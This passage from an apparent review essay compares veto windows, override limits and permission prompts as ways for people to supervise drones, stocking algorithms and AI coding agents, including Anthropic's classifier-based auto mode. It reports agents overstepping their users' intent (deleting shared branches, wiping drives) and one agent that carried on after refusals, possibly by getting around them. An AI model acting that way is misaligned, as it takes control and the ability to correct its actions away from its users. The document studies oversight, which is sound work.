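Sometimes new orders withdrew a target, and a red message and a sound alerted the operator, who then had to make sure no drone fired at it. Operators failed eight times, seven of them in the busier session. That session had more chances for this mistake (usually three, compared with two), but not seven times as many, so the faster pace probably mattered.

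The effect of the veto window is much less clear. The people using management by exception fired at more withdrawn targets than those using the passive or active versions. Cummings and Mitchell (2006), in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, suggest that this group showed automation bias, a tendency to go along with a computer without looking for evidence that it is wrong. But the manual group, who had to fire every shot themselves, made the most errors. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance, and eight errors are too few to show that a veto window causes missed stops.

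Operators using management by exception correctly cancelled an action 13 times, five times with the veto box and eight times by changing the drone's plan, even though removing a target took more steps than a veto. A company that judged its operators by counting vetoes would have missed most of their interventions.

### Experiments that favoured approval, or neither design

As Mitchell and colleagues describe the experiment, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had participants control one, two or four simulated drones manually, by consent (approving an action) or by exception (vetoing it in time). Participants performed best and were most aware of what was going on when they managed by consent, though they did not always rate it as less work.

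In 2004, Ruff and other colleagues again compared automation that waits for the operator's approval with automation that acts unless vetoed in time. Using two or four drones, they found no significant difference in performance or workload. Participants hardly ever let the veto period run out, because they consistently carried out the action themselves once the computer announced it. The default therefore had little chance to affect the outcome. In a follow-up with four drones and veto periods of different lengths, the two designs still performed equally well, but shorter periods increased workload and made performance worse.

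*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a 2007 review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, cites both of Ruff's experiments as evidence for consent, but the fuller account from MIT supports that reading only for the first experiment.

The disagreement comes partly from what the researchers compared. The MIT experiment had no level 5, so nobody in it approved a shot the computer had proposed. Cummings and Mitchell treat the active version as the closest equivalent, but its users did badly for a reason unrelated to approval, so their scores are weak evidence about management by consent. The software highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead, and users became absorbed in asking for later deadlines, often when a request had almost no chance of success.

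All three studies included people supervising four drones, so the number of drones doesn't explain the disagreement, but the computer's reliability might. Ruff's 2002 experiment also varied the quality of the computer's advice, whereas the MIT software followed its firing rules correctly and went wrong only when an operator failed to act on new orders. Approving each action is mostly wasted effort when a machine is nearly always right, but it gives the operator a chance to catch more mistakes when the machine is often wrong. Workload could matter too, because management by exception had an advantage at MIT only when the operators were very busy. Nobody has varied all these features in one experiment, so these explanations are guesses.

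The time allowed also differs greatly between systems. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also blame confusing displays and poor training, so more time alone might not have prevented the deaths. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable for firing weapons but reasonable for reconnaissance, where a mistake does less harm.

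An operator who must approve an action may still not understand it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents under a safe default, in which the computer acted only with the pilot's approval. Each descent contained a conflict, such as an instruction from air traffic control that the flight computer would carry out incorrectly. The pilots often missed the conflict and approved the action, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the computer did more than they expected.

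### More alerts than anyone can judge

Suppose an operator receives ten alerts a minute, each announcing an action that will go ahead in ten seconds unless she vetoes it, and she needs eight seconds to judge each one. She can judge at most 7.5 a minute (60 ÷ 8), so at least a quarter of the actions go unjudged.

The ten-second window makes this worse. If the alerts arrive exactly six seconds apart, she finishes the first at 8 seconds and the second at 16, just as its window closes. The third arrived at 12 seconds, so she has only six seconds left for it and needs eight. She has to skip it and wait for the fourth, so she misses one alert in three. A longer window could bring that share back down towards a quarter, but no lower.

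In an hour, 600 alerts arrive and the operator judges at most 450. The other 150 actions go ahead without anyone judging them under management by exception, but wait for approval under management by consent. Clearing that backlog would take the operator another 20 minutes, while new alerts kept arriving.

Whether it is worse to let the unjudged actions run or to hold them depends on how often the machine is wrong. Take the earlier losses of 100 for a harmful action and 5 for a needless stop. If 2% of the 150 unjudged actions were harmful, letting them all run would mean a loss of 300 from 3 harmful actions, and holding them all would mean a loss of 735 from 147 needless stops. If 10% were harmful, the loss would be 1,500 from letting them run and 675 from holding them. The two losses are equal when 4.8% are harmful, the same threshold at which an operator with no form to fill in should stop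 a single action. This may be one reason why experiments with different tasks favour different defaults.

Having to explain a veto takes up the same scarce time. If each explanation took 24 seconds to write, the operator would lose the time for three judgements with every veto. Under management by exception, three more actions would then go ahead unjudged. She would therefore have a good reason to avoid vetoing doubtful actions, even if nobody ever blamed her for a needless stop.

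Real operators also cannot judge alerts continuously. Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that operators should spend no more than 70% of their time dealing with the machines, or 42 seconds a minute. That is enough for about five alerts, so if ten arrive each minute, nearly half would go unjudged. To judge all ten, an operator would need to spend about four seconds on each.

Better displays can save some of that time. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016), Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues asked five experienced operators to check the engines and other systems of five simulated drones. Checking one drone took five minutes with a separate screen for each drone and a paper checklist. It took two minutes when all the readings appeared together and the software marked the abnormal ones. But checking a gauge is easier than judging whether complicated work is correct.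 In user studies of AI agents, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly improved their accuracy.

Even with more automation, operators can fail to notice that a drone needs their attention. In the MIT experiment, such lapses accounted for 63% of the drones' waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) estimates that these lapses reduce the number of drones one person can handle by 36%, even under management by exception.

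### Newer systems and shorter deadlines

Four drones is now a small number for one person to supervise, although American civil rules still require a waiver to fly more than one small drone at a time. According to *GURU* (2026), one person supervised 100 robots in field studies for DARPA, the American military's research agency, though the workload repeatedly passed the point of overload. The drone simulations of the early 2000s are therefore a poor guide to how many machines a person can supervise today. They remain useful because they directly compared approval with a veto, which most recent studies of AI and time pressure have not done.

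In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 Americans to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants first judged each review alone and then saw advice from an AI system that was wrong half the time. For a third of the reviews, they could earn a bonus only by answering correctly within 30 seconds. They took 20 seconds on average for these reviews, compared with 30 when there was no limit, so they hurried more than they needed to. When the advice came with an AI-written explanation, the time limit made them worse at using good advice to correct their own mistakes and worse at resisting bad advice. Overall accuracy fell only slightly.

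Participants who missed that deadline lost the bonus, but missing it did not trigger any action. The donation experiments showed that a two-second limit makes people much more likely to end up with the default. Haduong and Smith's result suggests that a deadline can also worsen judgement when there is no default. A veto window could therefore let some actions through unjudged and make the operator judge the rest less well.

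*Don't blame me* (2026) comes closer to real drone oversight. Participants watched videos of drone flights until a sound signaled them to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. Because everyone had the same time limit and the experiment was about how responsible people felt, designers cannot use it to decide how long a veto window should be.

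People may also use their time differently when they have their own task to finish. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said that when time was short, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the agent had done it. Some kept approving actions without thinking about what they were approving. Someone who does this provides little protection whether she must approve actions or can veto them, because she will let a harmful action through just as readily in either case.

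### Too early to justify, too late to fix

An operator with enough time to judge an action still has to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods (1999) studied this decision in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They had working air traffic controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers handle simulated incidents in a future system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions.

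Controllers found early intervention appealing but hard to justify, because it would reduce the traffic the airspace could handle. It would also add to their own work. If they waited, the need to step in became clearer, but they had to take over while the situation was getting worse. Automatic alarms did not remove the dilemma, because designers typically set them to go off too early or too late.

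The study did not compare controllers who had to justify stepping in with controllers who did not, so it can't show how much the need for a justification delayed them. It does show how that need can arise even when there is no form to fill out. Once a company has delegated a task to a machine, taking it back looks like an exception that needs evidence, and the evidence often comes late. The insurance company's operator faces the same problem. If she uses her two minutes to look for more mismatched customers, she will have a stronger reason to halt the agent, but the deletion will already have begun.

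## Limiting how often workers may override a stock algorithm

The air traffic controllers risked stepping in too late, but people also step in when they should leave a system alone. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. If many interventions are poor, limiting their number or making them harder to make could improve decisions by discouraging the weakest ones. The strongest field evidence for this comes from vending machines.

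### Two overrides per machine

*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese company that manages more than 59,000 smart vending machines and about 4,000 products. An algorithm set how much of each product to put in each machine. A worker who thought the amount was too high could stock less, which is called a downward override. For example, if the algorithm ordered 12 bottles of iced tea for a school, a worker who knew that the holidays were about to start might put in four.

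The researchers assigned each worker to one of three conditions: no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two downward overrides per machine. Unlimited overrides reduced inventory by 1.95% but also reduced sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides reduced inventory by 1.28% without harming sales.

With free overrides, a machine that holds 300 items and sells 100 a day would hold about six fewer items and sell about 1.2 fewer a day. With limited overrides, it would hold about four fewer and still sell 100 a day. So the overrides that the limit prevented would have removed about two more items from the machine and lost more than one sale a day. That is a bad trade unless stock is very expensive to hold, which it usually isn't. In *AutoVend* (2026), a simulated vending business based on a real company's sales records, storing an item costs 0.03 yuan a day.

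A small loss of sales under the limit could still have gone undetected. The experiment also tested only one limit, so it can't show whether a limit of one or five overrides per machine would have worked better. Zhao's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a talk about the study in October 2024, so the experiment is older than the paper.

### Whether workers chose better or just less often

Zhao and colleagues think the limit helped because workers saved their overrides for the products where their knowledge was most valuable. A worker with only two overrides has to compare the possible changes and pick the best, instead of changing every number that looks slightly wrong.

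People may also react too strongly when they see an algorithm make a mistake. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarises two laboratory experiments and a field study at a multinational retailer. After poor performance, managers made larger adjustments when they thought of the forecasting system as AI than when they thought of it as a traditional model. A limit could stop a worker who has just seen one bad order from changing ten others.

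The limited group's overrides were probably better as well as fewer. Fewer overrides would do less damage even if workers chose them no better, but that probably doesn't fully explain the results. The limited group reduced inventory about two-thirds as much as the free group did. If the two groups had made the same kind of overrides, the limited group should also have lost roughly two-thirds as many sales, or 0.78%. Zhao and colleagues found no such loss.

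The researchers tested their explanation by estimating "local average treatment effects". Comparing products that workers overrode with products they left alone would be misleading, because workers choose which products to override, and those may have been selling badly anyway. But the researchers had decided at random which workers could override. They could therefore compare whole groups of workers and attribute the difference in sales to the overrides:

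average effect of an override = difference in sales between the groups ÷ difference in the share of products overridden

Suppose that all products sell equally well, and that workers with free overrides changed 10% of products while workers with limited overrides changed 5% (both percentages are invented). If total sales fell by 1.19% with free overrides, the average override reduced sales of the overridden product by about 12%. If total sales stayed the same with limited overrides, those overrides did not reduce sales on average. Zhao and colleagues used this method to confirm that workers under the limit chose better products to override.

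The method assumes that the right to override affects sales only through the overrides workers make. This could be wrong if workers who are not allowed to override become careless about restocking. Workers with only two overrides may also think harder about each one, which would improve the results even if they chose the same products. The reason for any improvement hardly matters to the vending company, but it matters more to anyone who wants to use a limit elsewhere, because workers need several options to compare in order to choose well, but not to think harder.

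### Who gained, and what workers had to gain

The limit brought the largest gains for experienced workers, products in their growth stage and products with high incentives. Experienced workers probably know more things that the algorithm doesn't, such as which office is about to close. Past sales are a poor guide to a product whose popularity is still changing, so a worker's knowledge should help more during the growth stage. When Zhao and colleagues simulated a policy tailored to individual cases, the probability of a sale rose by a further 9.1%. They did not test this version on real workers.

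The result for high-incentive products suggests that workers choose more carefully when they have more to gain. But the researchers randomised the right to override, not the incentives, so other differences between the products may explain the result.

Workers' own incentives can also lead them to override an algorithm. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examined 19,417 product-store combinations at a supermarket chain, where managers consistently changed the orders an automated system suggested. The researchers point out that managers may do this if their incentives differ from the system's goal of minimising costs. A limit on the number of changes would make such managers choose which ones to make, but they might pick those that suited them best.

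The same could happen with the insurance company's operator, because a limit makes people rank their interventions by what matters to them. If she would be blamed for a delayed report but not for lost customer records, she would save her halts for actions that threatened the report.

### Limiting the size or the quality of interventions

Companies can limit how far people depart from an algorithm instead of how often. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) compared the two kinds of limit in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by asking 288 people to predict how well 20 students had done on a maths test. Most participants had to choose between using a statistical model's forecasts and using their own. The model was chosen by 32% of those who could not change its forecasts, 73% of those who could change any ten of the 20, and 76% of those who could change all of them by up to 10 percentiles.

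The two limits led to similar accuracy. People who could change ten forecasts moved them further from the model's figures, so Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that limiting the size of changes may work better. But of those who chose the model with ten changes allowed, only 39% used all ten, so the limit did little to constrain most of them.

Evidence from business suggests the opposite. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) cites an analysis of demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where people's small adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate and their large ones tended to improve them. A limit on size would allow the harmful adjustments and block the useful ones. The two findings are compatible if large adjustments help only when people have information that the algorithm lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues gave their participants the same information about each student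 that the model had. A planner, by contrast, may know that a big customer has just left. A limit on the number of adjustments lets her act on that knowledge in full, provided she doesn't use them up on trivial corrections.

The fashion retailer Zalando tried a more direct approach, blocking price changes that it expected to do badly. Its algorithm sets prices by default, and managers can override it to offer a bigger discount. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two field experiments there. The first covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only overrides that a company measure predicted would be poor. Blocking them raised profits. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking every override reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits. Overrides that the measure rated highly increased profits,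 so the managers were adding something the algorithm lacked.

This kind of filter is hard to apply to a halt button. Zalando's measure predicted the difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. A filter for halts would have to predict whether the agent's action was harmful, and a company that could do this reliably could use the prediction to stop the action directly. If the prediction came from the agent, the filter would tend to block halts exactly when the agent was wrong about its own work.

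Another alternative is to automate the cases where the AI is confident and give people the uncertain ones, as *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes. The paper found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, so asking them to check those cases gained little. But this approach depends on the AI being confident only when it is likely to be right. If the insurance company's agent were sure that the 3,000 records were duplicates, its operator would never see the deletion.

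All these methods except Zalando's and Agarwal's rely on people to recognise which cases most need them, and the evidence that people can do this is mixed. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) cites a study of a child maltreatment hotline, where staff were more likely to override an AI tool's recommendation when the tool had made a mistake. But in the experiment in *Putting a human in the loop*, participants were less likely to change the least accurate recommendations, and changed them by less when they did. People who behave this way would use a limited number of overrides on the wrong cases. Neither study limited overrides, so we don't know whether a limit would have made people more selective.

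### Why stock is a poor guide to safety

Even if a limit filters out the weakest interventions, they may still be worth making. Suppose a worker wants to make six overrides. She is right about 80% of the time on the two she feels surest of, and 30% of the time on the other four. The table compares the value of her overrides when she is restocking a machine and when she is stopping an AI agent. For restocking, a right override gains 1 and a wrong one loses 1. For the agent, a right override prevents a loss of 100 and a wrong one loses 5, as in the threshold model.

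| Task | Two surest overrides | Other four | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restocking a machine | +1.2 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Stopping an agent | +158 | +106 | +264 |

A limit of two turns a small loss into a gain for the vending company. The insurance company gives up 106 under the same limit, although its operator is just as good at telling right decisions from wrong ones. Most of the stops that the limit prevents would have been needless, but missing the few necessary ones loses far more than avoiding the needless ones saves.

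The vending company can also correct its mistakes. In *AutoVend*, a worker who removes surplus items from a machine returns them to the warehouse, and the visit costs 35 yuan. Understocking loses some sales until somebody refills the machine. Because these errors are small and frequent, a company can judge a policy by its average result and adjust it. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on managing AI systems that act by themselves, warns that average performance is a weak guide when stakes are high, because rare failures can account for most of the harm. A limit on halts could reduce disruption for a year without a serious incident, then block a halt that was needed to prevent one.

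A limit on vetoes would be most likely to fail when several dangerous actions came close together. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions, for example, may repeat the same error in every file it touches. If an operator may veto only two actions a day and the agent attempts five dangerous ones, three go ahead however well she chooses. The insurance company's halt button is safer in this respect because it stops all of the agent's work, so one halt would deal with all five, unless the operator had already used up her allowance.

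Running out of vetoes is a particular danger because an agent's actions arrive one after another. A restocking worker can presumably look over the whole machine before deciding which two products to override, but the operator has to decide about each action without knowing what comes next. Suppose she has one veto left and expects one more doubtful action that day, equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of being harmful. Saving the veto for that action would be worth 47.5 on average, so she should use it now only if the current action is more than 50% likely to do harm. Without a limit, her threshold would be 4.8%.

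### A limit compared with a form

The vending experiment varied how many overrides workers could make. It did not compare workers who had to give a reason with workers who didn't, so it is not evidence that the insurance company's form would improve its operator's choices.

A limit places no burden on the operator until she is in danger of reaching it, but once she reaches it she can't make any more stops. A form adds the same burden to every stop but never prevents one. Suppose five actions in a day each have a 50% chance of harm. An operator with no restrictions would stop them all, with an expected loss of 12.5 from needless stops. With a form that adds a burden of 10 per stop, she would still stop them all, because 50% is well above her threshold of 14.3%, and the total expected loss would be 62.5. With a limit of two vetoes, the expected loss would be 155, nearly all of it from the three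 actions she had to let through.

On quiet days, a form does more harm than a limit. An operator with one mild doubt and two unused vetoes can use one without running short. A form would discourage her even if she hadn't stopped anything for months. It may also deter the wrong people, because operators who hate paperwork or fear their manager may have good evidence. A limit affects everyone equally and makes each operator compare her own cases.

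Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people who could modify a model's forecasts, even slightly, became more tolerant of its errors and more likely to believe that it was better than they were. This was good for accuracy, because the model was better. But the effect could matter for safety, because an operator with a small allowance of vetoes might also come to trust her agent more, whether or not that trust was warranted.

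## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Users of AI coding agents can refuse the agent's actions, but they rarely do. A coding agent is a program that carries out instructions given in ordinary language, such as "fix the login page". It reads and edits files, runs commands on the user's computer, checks the results and chooses the next step, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Many agents show a permission prompt and wait for the user's answer before taking a step that could do damage.

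### Three ways to say yes

Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a page in the manual for its agent Claude Code, shows a typical prompt for permission to run a project's tests. The user can say yes, say yes and not be asked again about similar commands, say yes and let software approve later actions, or say no.

If the user doesn't answer a permission prompt, the agent waits, so it works under management by consent and pauses by default. But if she wants the work finished, she has to write something to refuse a command, while approving it takes one keypress. A bare "No" ends the agent's turn, and it does nothing more until she writes a new instruction. She can avoid that by opening a comment field and typing a reason for refusing, which Claude Code passes to the agent so that it can carry on.

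This burden is asymmetric but mild. The user gives her reason to a program rather than to a manager, as the insurance company's halt form requires, so it takes effort and time but doesn't expose her to blame. In older versions, she could also reverse her answer by accident. If she pressed Shift+Tab while typing a comment about a file edit, the program discarded the comment and allowed the action until the session ended.

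### Prompts approved and plans rejected

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company attributes these rates to approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less when a system asks them to approve many actions, most of them harmless.

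As with the drug warnings that doctors dismiss, the approval rate alone can't show whether users are judging the prompts well. Users would approve 97% if 3% of the agent's actions were bad and they caught every one, but also if they refused 3% of prompts at random. The rise from 93% is just as hard to interpret, because over the same period the agents improved and some users moved to automatic approval.

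Fatigue is plausible, though, because careful reading takes a lot of time. Anthropic says that prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. To use invented numbers, suppose a programmer gets 200 prompts a day and needs 15 seconds to read each one properly. Reading them all would take 50 minutes. If one prompt in 2,000 is for a command that would do serious harm, she has to read for more than eight hours for each harmful command she could catch. She may reasonably decide this isn't worth it, unless the harm would set her back more than a day's work.

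Claude Code can also write a plan and ask for approval before it starts, and the same users reject 39% of these plans. To reject a plan, the user chooses "No, keep planning" and then tells the agent what to change. Having to explain a refusal therefore doesn't stop people from refusing, at least when the explanation improves the work they get.

Unlike prompts, a plan also comes only once, before the agent has done much work, and a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach. Plans are also easier to judge than prompts. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes as the case where users get the least information.

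Rejecting plans doesn't prove that users judge independently. In October 2026, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* reported a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour at a point where experts could reasonably disagree. The analysts went with that option 86% of the time.

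Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any command and 43% for rules that are nearly as broad, such as allowing anything run through Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost every prompt. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines people who switched off nearly all protection with people who were just tired of approving the same test.

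Experience seems to change how people supervise an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let about 20% of sessions run with every action approved automatically, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. Some of them may have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble, so skipping prompts isn't always a sign of neglect.

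### One dangerous command

To find out whether people read permission prompts, researchers need to show them a command they should refuse. Anthropic did this in a test environment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

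The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both the classifier and a human reviewer, 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%) would have failed. Together, they would have stopped only six more dangerous commands than the classifier alone.

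Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say how it decided when to show the dangerous commands. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who saw them late may have differed from those who saw them early, or may have been doing different tasks.

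Fatigue within a session also explains only a small part of the result. If testers had refused 17% of dangerous commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143 and still missed more than 80%. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their normal work, and others may not have understood what the commands did.

The participants also had little reason to care. The code wasn't theirs, they couldn't lose anything in a test environment, and they were probably keen to finish. A programmer who sees a command to delete her own company's database might look more closely. The 13.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about how often people catch dangerous commands at work, but good evidence that some people approve them without much thought.

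Anthropic's article doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the study, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The classifier probably didn't succeed simply by blocking a lot, though, because an earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions when Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees.

Anthropic also sells the product that did well. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepted that automatic approval is better than constant prompts. But he pointed out that the classifier let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Other automated approvers can be much worse. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), three of them blocked the harmful command in only 2% to 15%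 of dangerous tasks involving files.

### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic calls automatic approval by its classifier "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project need no check, and most other actions go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision.

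In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project). The agent searched for branches that matched a pattern and tried to delete them from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. The classifier is supposed to block this because the request was vague and the deletion permanent. The insurance company's operator faces much the same problem, since her agent has to guess which records count as duplicates.

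The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, the second stage reasons through the case and can reverse the decision. The design puts an asymmetric burden on stopping because only decisions to block are reviewed. Anthropic measured how this affected both wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed actions.

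| | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The burden of justifying a stop nearly eliminated needless stops but more than doubled the share of harmful actions that got through. If 10 actions in 10,000 are harmful, the second stage prevents about 810 needless stops and lets through one more harmful action. That is worthwhile unless a missed stop is almost 800 times as bad as a needless one. It could be that bad if the action would destroy a company's only copy of its data, especially since the agent often only has to try again after a needless stop.

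These results describe software, and a person asked to reason before stopping might respond differently. The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 real actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected some of the 52 because an employee had refused the action, so at least some people were reading their prompts. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

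When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action and retry it. For some actions, such as sending secret data outside the company, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. A risky action now stays blocked unless the user makes an effort to allow it.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. If 0.4% of harmless actions were blocked, those blocks alone would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 harmless actions. With only the first stage, they would reach it after about 235.

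An agent can't go back to permission prompts when nobody is there to answer them. In March, Anthropic said Claude Code would end an unattended run when it reached either limit. The later documentation says Claude Code refuses the action but lets the agent keep working. This avoids losing the rest of the task, but it also gives an agent that keeps attempting harmful actions more chances to find one the classifier allows.

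Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview in March 2026 and opened it to all users on 10 July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, although users who had already chosen a different default could keep it. By late September, a new version had made auto mode the default more widely (Aleinikov, *Claude Code Modes Compared*, 2026). According to the current edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, and no longer only on some subscriptions. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, so the change now affects people who don't write software.

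The company doesn't present auto mode as a replacement for careful human review. In March it wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. In August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It analysed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to data analysis. An AI model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how clearly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

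Users chose their own approval mode, and Anthropic had advised them to review high-stakes work manually. If they followed that advice, manual sessions would have contained more actions that could damage a live system, regardless of which mode was safer.

Comparing harm rates only among flagged sessions can also mislead, because the rates depend on how many sessions are flagged. If each mode produced ten seriously harmful sessions, all of them flagged, and the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto-mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the amount of harm was the same. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report how often sessions in each mode caused harm, whether or not they were flagged. Even then, only random assignment could separate the effect of auto mode from differences between users and their tasks.

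The comparison shows that some serious harm occurred despite manual approval, but it can't show how much more harm there would have been without any prompts.

### What programmers say about approving

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

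One interviewee said that agents were supposed to save time, but "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests started to look alike. A third, with three hours to deliver some work, said they wouldn't read anything and would just test the result. The main reasons interviewees gave for not paying attention were that the requests were familiar, that there were too many of them, and that they had deadlines. The effort of explaining a refusal was not among the main reasons.

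Respondents also said their care varied with the request. About three-quarters said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain more access to the system, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly a quarter said they would never let an agent delete files. If these reports are accurate, people could approve 97% of requests overall and still pay much closer attention to the few that matter. But people often think they are more careful than they are, and the survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media.

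Some practitioners weren't sure what a refusal achieved. After one of them refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it stopped asking and carried on. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. People have less reason to make the effort of refusing when a refusal may not work. Salerno and colleagues want agents to distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the insurance company's operator refuses a deletion, for example, she doesn't want the agent to empty the same records instead.

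### Prompts in reports of lost files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as agents wiping whole drives, and others described flaws or demonstrated attacks. Among the reports of harm or attacks that showed whether recovery was possible, the damage was at least partly permanent in 40%, easy to reverse in 31%, and reversible with considerable effort in the rest.

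Weak user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, users had let actions run without prompts, in 31 a prompt hadn't given them enough information to make a sensible decision, and a few involved both. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains, and the user can't tell from the prompt what that code does.

These reports can't show how much riskier it is to skip prompts, because people post about disasters and rarely about sessions that went well. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts turned off. The similarity proves little, since the two figures cover different products and periods, but the reports alone don't show that sessions without prompts go wrong unusually often.

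Zhong and colleagues propose moving most of the review to the end of the agent's task. They built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user can see which files changed and reject the changes, so she doesn't have to predict what a command will do. The agent can also inspect and undo its own mistakes. In 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the system held the changes from the other three for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

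A list of changes at the end can be long, and a tired user may accept it as readily as she accepted the prompts. But she judges it only once and can reject the changes before they reach her real files. Undoing changes doesn't help once an agent has read a password and sent it to someone else, so YoloFS still asks for permission before an agent opens sensitive files.

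## Standing permission rules for everyday AI assistants

YoloFS lets a user delay her decision until the agent has finished. She could instead decide before it starts by setting a standing rule, such as "never delete anything", that applies to every later action of that kind.

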